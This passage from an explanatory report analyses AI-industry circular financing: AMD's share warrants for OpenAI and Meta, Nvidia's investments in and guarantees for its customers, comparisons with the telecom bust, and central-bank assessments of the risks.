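Still, a discount that could reach three-quarters of the price is extraordinary, and AMD probably did not intend to offer one that large. When the companies signed, the shares were worth about a quarter of the expected sales, and OpenAI might never have earned them all. AMD's share price then nearly tripled, which raised the potential discount.

AMD granted Meta a very similar warrant in February 2026. According to Boardroom Alpha, the terms are again 160 million shares, 6 GW and a final price condition of $600. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Meta's deal covers up to $60 billion of chips over five years. If that is right, the full Meta warrant was worth more in November than the chips Meta has to buy to earn it.

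### Could the jump in AMD's shares pay for the chips?

AMD's shares rose so much on the day of the OpenAI announcement that the deal can seem to pay for itself. They were up as much as 37% in early trading, according to Quartz, and Reportify's *AMD Shares Surge 24% After Announcing Multibillion-Dollar Deal OpenAI* reports a 24% gain. AMD had been worth $267 billion, according to RTÉ, so a 24% rise added about $64 billion to its market value.

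The $64 billion gain went to AMD's existing shareholders, not to OpenAI or AMD itself. OpenAI's potential 160 million shares rose in value by only about $6 billion that day, to roughly $33 billion, and OpenAI could not sell any of them. Before it can, it has to take a gigawatt of chips, which somebody has to pay for with other money.

The argument is stronger over a longer period. If AMD's shares reach $600 and OpenAI buys all 6 GW, OpenAI could sell its shares for up to $96 billion and recover most of what the chips cost, although selling so many might push the price down. The money would come from stock market investors, and the stake of AMD's existing shareholders would be diluted. This circular financing works only while investors value AMD highly, which they do partly because of the sales that the warrant helped it win.

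### How AMD's accounts show the discount

US accounting rules generally treat anything of value that a seller gives a customer as a price cut, unless the customer supplies something separate in return. If a company sells chips for $100 and gives the buyer shares worth $20 on the day it grants them, it reports revenue of $80. Its revenue is still $80 if the shares are later worth $40. Where the rules require the company to keep revaluing its promise to give the shares, it records the extra $20 as a separate expense.

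In the third quarter of 2026, AMD booked a non-cash charge of $1,097 million for the OpenAI and Meta warrants, the first time they had affected its reported earnings. AMD will revalue the warrants every quarter, mainly according to its share price, and its chief financial officer, Jean Hu, expects the revaluations to grow. This suggests that the charge is the second kind of cost in the example, not the cut in revenue.

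AMD also reports adjusted earnings, which exclude the charge. They were $2.09 a share that quarter, compared with $1.46 under standard accounting rules, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). The charge was 66 cents a share, which more than accounts for the difference. An investor who looks only at revenue and adjusted earnings could miss most of the discount. If AMD measures the discount at its October 2025 share price, the OpenAI warrant can reduce its revenue by at most about $26 billion, even though the shares were worth three times as much a year later.

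But the discount appears in AMD's accounts, whereas Nvidia reports the full price of its chips when it pays a fair price for its investment in a customer.

### Is it a good deal for AMD's shareholders?

AMD had 1.63 billion shares at the end of January 2026 (AMD, 2026). If OpenAI receives all 160 million shares, it will own 8.9% of the enlarged company. OpenAI and Meta together would own about 16%. To leave the other shareholders no worse off, the OpenAI deal has to make AMD about 10% more valuable than it would otherwise be.

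Investors expected it to do better than that and pushed AMD's shares up 24% on the first day, knowing about the warrant. AMD called the partnership a "true win-win" in its announcement and said the warrant would align the two companies' interests. The price conditions help with this, because the final tranche can vest only if AMD's shares reach $600, more than three and a half times their price before the deal. At that price, existing shareholders would have gained about $710 billion, compared with $96 billion for OpenAI.

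AMD also hoped that OpenAI would bring in other buyers. Parameter quotes AMD's strategy chief, Mat Hein, calling OpenAI a pioneer with "a lot of influence over the broader ecosystem". Meta followed, but it got the same number of shares as OpenAI. OpenAI's discount may therefore have helped AMD win a second big customer, but it may also have set the price AMD had to pay to do so.

The weakness in AMD's case is that its shares can rise for reasons unrelated to OpenAI, such as general enthusiasm for AI stocks, and OpenAI still benefits. It is also hard to know how much AMD would have sold without the warrants. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters that the incentives played a part in some of the sales, but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia was the bigger factor. That seems plausible, as AMD's data-centre revenue nearly doubled in a year to $8.5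 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when MI450 shipments were only starting, though this growth doesn't show that AMD had to offer so much.

AMD has begun to invest cash in its customers too. *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026) reports that AMD committed $1 billion to Meta's share offering in October 2026. AMD has also agreed to invest in Anthropic. These investments resemble Nvidia's more closely than the warrants do.

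### How far deployment and vesting have got

Neither OpenAI nor Meta had earned any AMD shares by 26 September 2026. AMD began shipping MI450 chips around then, roughly on schedule, but OpenAI's first tranche vests only after AMD has delivered a full gigawatt. AMD expects to say more during 2027 about when the new shares will start to appear.

In November 2026 TensorWave, a neocloud, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-powered capacity for six years. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the first of it should come online in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. AMD's venture arm has invested in TensorWave, so some of AMD's own money will help pay for the AMD chips used in the deal.

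That contract covers less than 8% of the 6 GW. OpenAI has until October 2030 to complete the purchases and meet the other conditions. If it stops after the first gigawatt, it can still earn the first tranche, but the rest of the warrant will lapse.

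## Do the deals create false demand, and who would bear the losses?

Smith distinguishes two fears about circular deals. One is that they inflate companies' revenue, so that investors overvalue the shares or lend too much. The other is that they link the AI companies financially, so that trouble at one spreads to the rest. The second can be true even if the first is false, because a supplier can lose a lot of money on a customer who really wanted the product.

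### The sceptics' argument

The argument that the deals create false demand has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Suppliers fund their customers.
2. The customers could not buy as much without that money or credit.
3. The people and businesses that use AI do not pay enough to cover what it costs.
4. So suppliers' reported sales, and the share prices based on them, overstate the demand for AI.

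The conclusion follows only if the second and third premises are both true. If OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere, Nvidia's investment changed who paid for the chips but not how many OpenAI bought. If users will eventually pay enough, Nvidia has only advanced money for a sound investment.

In *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)*, the technology writer Ed Zitron (2026) follows the money from Nvidia's investment in OpenAI back to Nvidia's chip sales. Defenders of the deals usually reply that many other customers are buying chips too, but Zitron objects that nobody can measure how many. In *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, Financial Times columnist Rana Foroohar (2026) worries more about what happens if the "Jenga tower" of Nvidia's vendor financing collapses. The economist Paul Krugman, whom Smith quotes, more cautiously calls circular money flows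 a possible "warning sign".

Zitron's best example is SB Energy, the developer of the Ohio campus. Its filing for a stock market listing shows a backlog of $439 billion. OpenAI, which owns part of the company, is due to take 99.4% of the capacity SB Energy is building. Only about $13 billion of the backlog falls within the next four years, and SB Energy has to spend $178 billion on construction to earn all of it. In the first half of 2026, its data-centre business had revenue of $653,000.

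SB Energy's business is extremely circular, but it is weak evidence that today's chip sales are inflated, because most of its data centres have not been built yet and hold no chips. It does show how much of the industry's expected revenue can depend on one customer.

### Do suppliers fund their customers?

The deals create false demand on a large scale. Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve (Fed) governor, said in November 2026 that large cloud companies and chipmakers had put more than $100 billion in total into AI developers and cloud start-ups, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). The recipients use the money to buy or rent chips and computing from their investors.

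The Ohio deal is circular even if OpenAI makes every payment, because SB Energy's lenders are relying on Nvidia's credit to build a site that will hold Nvidia's chips, and some of the money OpenAI pays will have come from Nvidia's $30 billion investment. In its August blog post, Nvidia denied that the guarantee was circular financing, writing, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease."

Other defenders accept the label and argue that the deals make sense. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, has said that the companies are working together to handle a sudden change in supply and demand. *What Are Circular AI Chip Deals, and Should Investors Be Worried?*, published by the investment research firm Morningstar while the $100 billion plan was still in place, treats the deals as arm's-length transactions. Morningstar sees some risk that Nvidia could push chips onto OpenAI to meet a quarterly sales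 target, but considers this unlikely because such tactics usually end badly for chipmakers. Nvidia has even less reason to push chips onto CoreWeave, because it has promised to rent the capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell.

### How much of the demand could Nvidia's money explain?

Even Nvidia's original plan to invest $100 billion would have covered only a minority of OpenAI's costs. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion, while *The Financial Structure of the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (Passmore, 2026) gives $50 billion to $60 billion. At those prices, ten gigawatts would cost between $410 billion and $600 billion. The $100 billion would have paid for 17% to 24% of that, and the $30 billion Nvidia actually invested would pay for 5% to 7%.

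The same comparison is possible for Nvidia's whole business, using the money it spent on shares and the revenue in its accounts.

| | Nvidia's investments | Nvidia's revenue | Investments as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2026 | $17.5bn | $215.9bn | 8% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $42.4bn | $177.8bn | 24% |

The first row covers private companies and infrastructure funds, and the second covers all share purchases. Nvidia does not say how much went to customers, so both rows may include companies that buy few of its chips. Most of the increase comes from the $30 billion for OpenAI.

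If every dollar of the $42.4 billion had come back as an order that Nvidia would not otherwise have received, its revenue for the six months without those orders would have been about $135 billion, still 49% more than a year earlier. Nvidia's own cash therefore cannot account for most of its sales, but on this extreme assumption it could account for almost half of the growth. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, so its $30 billion investment in OpenAI equals about 24 days of sales at that rate.

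The ratio could understate Nvidia's influence for two reasons. First, Nvidia's money and guarantees help customers borrow from others. At New Street's ratio, $30 billion invested in OpenAI would correspond to $105 billion of chip purchases, though over several years. Second, cloud companies that take no money from Nvidia also buy its chips to serve OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Zitron cites analysts' estimates that those two companies provide more than 70% of the AI revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

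Nvidia's sales figures partly fit this concern. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the October quarter. Sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses were $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, while sales to the largest cloud companies grew by about 70%. The faster-growing group includes most of the neoclouds that Nvidia supports, but it also includes many ordinary businesses, so the growth does not prove that Nvidia paid for it.

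The ratio could also be too high, because some customers would have bought the chips anyway. Morningstar makes this point about OpenAI, which needed Nvidia's chips before Nvidia offered it $100 billion. When chips are scarce, another buyer may be waiting for any that OpenAI cannot afford. In that case, Nvidia's investment helps OpenAI get chips ahead of other buyers but has little effect on total sales. Oracle was able to rent out four-year-old chips at higher prices, which suggests that buyers were waiting for chips in 2026.

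The second premise is much stronger for individual customers than for the industry as a whole. Barr said the investments are a small share of the suppliers' balance sheets but essential to the smaller companies that receive them. Nvidia offered the Ohio guarantee because OpenAI's credit was too weak, but it says most of its business will still come from customers who can secure their own sites.

### Do users pay enough?

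People and businesses pay a lot for AI. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Experienced forecasters had expected the two companies to reach $90 billion by the end of the year. Circular financing can't easily explain growth this fast, because chipmakers don't pay for most ChatGPT subscriptions.

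OpenAI's commitments are large even compared with that figure. Its Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year, which would equal 60% of the two companies' combined revenue. If OpenAI earned half of the $100 billion, the contract would cost more than its entire revenue. OpenAI also has to pay CoreWeave, its other suppliers, its staff and, from 2028, the rent in Ohio.

OpenAI does not have to pay its suppliers all at once, but its revenue has to grow at least as fast as they add capacity. If it spent 60% of its revenue on computing, it would need revenue of $100 billion a year to pay for an average year of the Oracle contract alone. Until it reaches that level, it depends on investors, some of whom are its suppliers. Its losses in the meantime are hard to determine from outside because, unlike Oracle and CoreWeave, it does not publish quarterly accounts.

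Demand also depends on price. A customer who pays $20 a month for a service that costs $30 to provide has shown real demand, but might leave if the price rose to $30. The third premise is therefore true of OpenAI's commitments at its mid-2026 revenue, but could become false if revenue keeps growing or computing gets cheaper. Calling the demand false goes too far. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) gives a more defensible warning that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

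### How good is the telecom comparison?

The comparison with Lucent is strongest for the customers, because in both booms suppliers backed companies that could not borrow enough on their own credit. Nvidia's guarantees are also large relative to its revenue, as Lucent's commitments were. The most Nvidia could owe on its guarantees in October 2026 was $118 billion, about 33% of its revenue over the previous four quarters. Lucent's loans and guarantees to customers, drawn or undrawn, were 28% of its revenue in 2000.

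Nvidia is much better able to bear a loss than Lucent was. It earned $118 billion after tax in the six months to July 2026, equal to the most it could owe under the guarantees. Most of those guarantees also have not taken effect yet, while Lucent's customers had already drawn billions in financing.

Nvidia's biggest customers are also richer than the telephone start-ups were. The Fed found that strong cash flow had limited the large cloud companies' need to borrow until 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That advantage is shrinking. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, be more than the cash their operations bring in.

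An AI bust could be worse than the telecom bust in one way, because less of what was built would stay useful. Optical fibre laid in the 1990s lasted for decades, so later internet companies could use what bankrupt telecom companies had built. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which newer chips make obsolete within years. Only the buildings and power supply, which make up the other third, would keep much of their value through a long slump.

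A bust could also happen, and lenders could lose money, even if AI is widely used. In February 2026, Barr described a scenario in which AI becomes as common as email or smartphones but earns less than investors expected, and he compared the result to the overbuilding of fibre, according to Fortune (2026).

### Who loses if OpenAI cannot pay?

OpenAI would probably miss large payments only after investors had refused to give it more money. Its shareholders would therefore lose first, followed by the companies that built for it.

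| Who | What they would lose | What would soften the loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shareholders, including Nvidia, Amazon and SoftBank | Much or all of their investment | Little |
| SB Energy | Nearly all its expected revenue | Nvidia's guarantee on finished buildings in the first 4.25 GW |
| Oracle | Rent averaging about $60bn a year, while its debts remain | New tenants and its other businesses |
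| CoreWeave | What remains of contracts worth up to $22.4bn | Other customers, and Nvidia's promise to rent unsold capacity |
| Lenders to these companies | Interest and part of their loans | Chips, buildings and guarantees |

Oracle would lose far more if OpenAI defaulted in the first year than in the fourth. At Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt, 4.5 GW costs about $185 billion to build and equip. OpenAI would have to pay the average rent for about three years before Oracle recovered that sum, and longer if power, staff and interest are included.

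Lenders to SB Energy's Ohio data centres have the least protection before the rent begins. If OpenAI failed in 2027, they could be left with half-built data centres and no guarantee. CoreWeave is also only partly protected, because Nvidia's promise was initially worth $6.3 billion, a little over a quarter of the value of CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI.

Nvidia would lose in several ways at once. At the end of July 2026 it held shares worth $94 billion, some of them in companies such as Intel that have little to do with OpenAI. Gains on shares had provided 17% of its pre-tax profit over the previous six months, and those gains could turn into losses. It might also have to pay out on its guarantees. Its largest exposure, however, is its commitments to suppliers, which rose to $390 billion in October, more than three years' worth at that quarter's cost of sales. Nvidia needs sales to keep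 growing to use everything it has ordered, and would have this problem even if it had never invested in a customer.

### Why guarantees fall due at the worst time

In a slump, more customers default and each guaranteed asset fetches less, so the two effects multiply.

Suppose a chipmaker guarantees ten data centres at $10 billion each. In a normal year, one tenant fails and the site is still worth $9 billion to somebody else, so the chipmaker pays $1 billion. In a slump, four tenants fail and each of their sites is worth only $4 billion, so the chipmaker pays $6 billion on each. The total is $24 billion, which is 24 times the bill in a normal year, although only four times as many tenants failed.

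The same is true of guarantees on the chips themselves, which the Fed says GPU makers also provide. If lenders seize thousands of chips and sell them at once, the price of used chips falls, which increases the payments due on other guarantees. The used chips also compete with the chipmaker's new products. Years of low payments during a boom are therefore poor evidence of what a guarantee will cost.

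### What the central banks found

The Fed's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 was the first in years to include a section on borrowing for data centres, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Fed counted more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear as debt on the balance sheets of seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle). More than $1 trillion of this is for leases that have not started, and the rest is for purchase contracts and guarantees.

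Very little of the $3 trillion is a promise to cover somebody else's debts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the companies' filings and got these amounts:

| Commitments around June 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet started | $1.14tn | 36% |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93tn | 61% |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | $0.115tn | 4% |

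Adding the Ohio guarantee, which Nvidia signed in August, raises the guarantees to about 7% of the total. Most of the rest is what the seven companies have agreed to pay for their own buildings, power and supplies. They will receive these in return, so the $3 trillion is not an estimate of losses. The Fed warns that the figures add up payments over many years without discounting them and are not directly comparable with debt. The total also leaves out what OpenAI, CoreWeave and SB Energy owe.

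The Fed examines how the companies are connected and concludes that the largest technology firms "may absorb losses in the event of a future downturn", because they have used their own credit to support weaker companies. That would protect some lenders at the expense of the large firms' shareholders. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the sector, but that includes loans to technology giants and utilities that could survive an AI slump.

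Barr was not very worried about direct losses, because debt still pays for a limited part of the boom and the largest banks have plenty of capital. He worried more that hedge funds, which have borrowed heavily, might have to sell quickly if AI shares fell, pushing prices down further. Investors would also struggle to tell who was exposed, which could make them sell more. If companies cut their AI investment and households felt poorer, the economy would slow even without a banking crisis.

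The Bank of England reached a similar view later that month. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made stress in one area more likely to spread, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.
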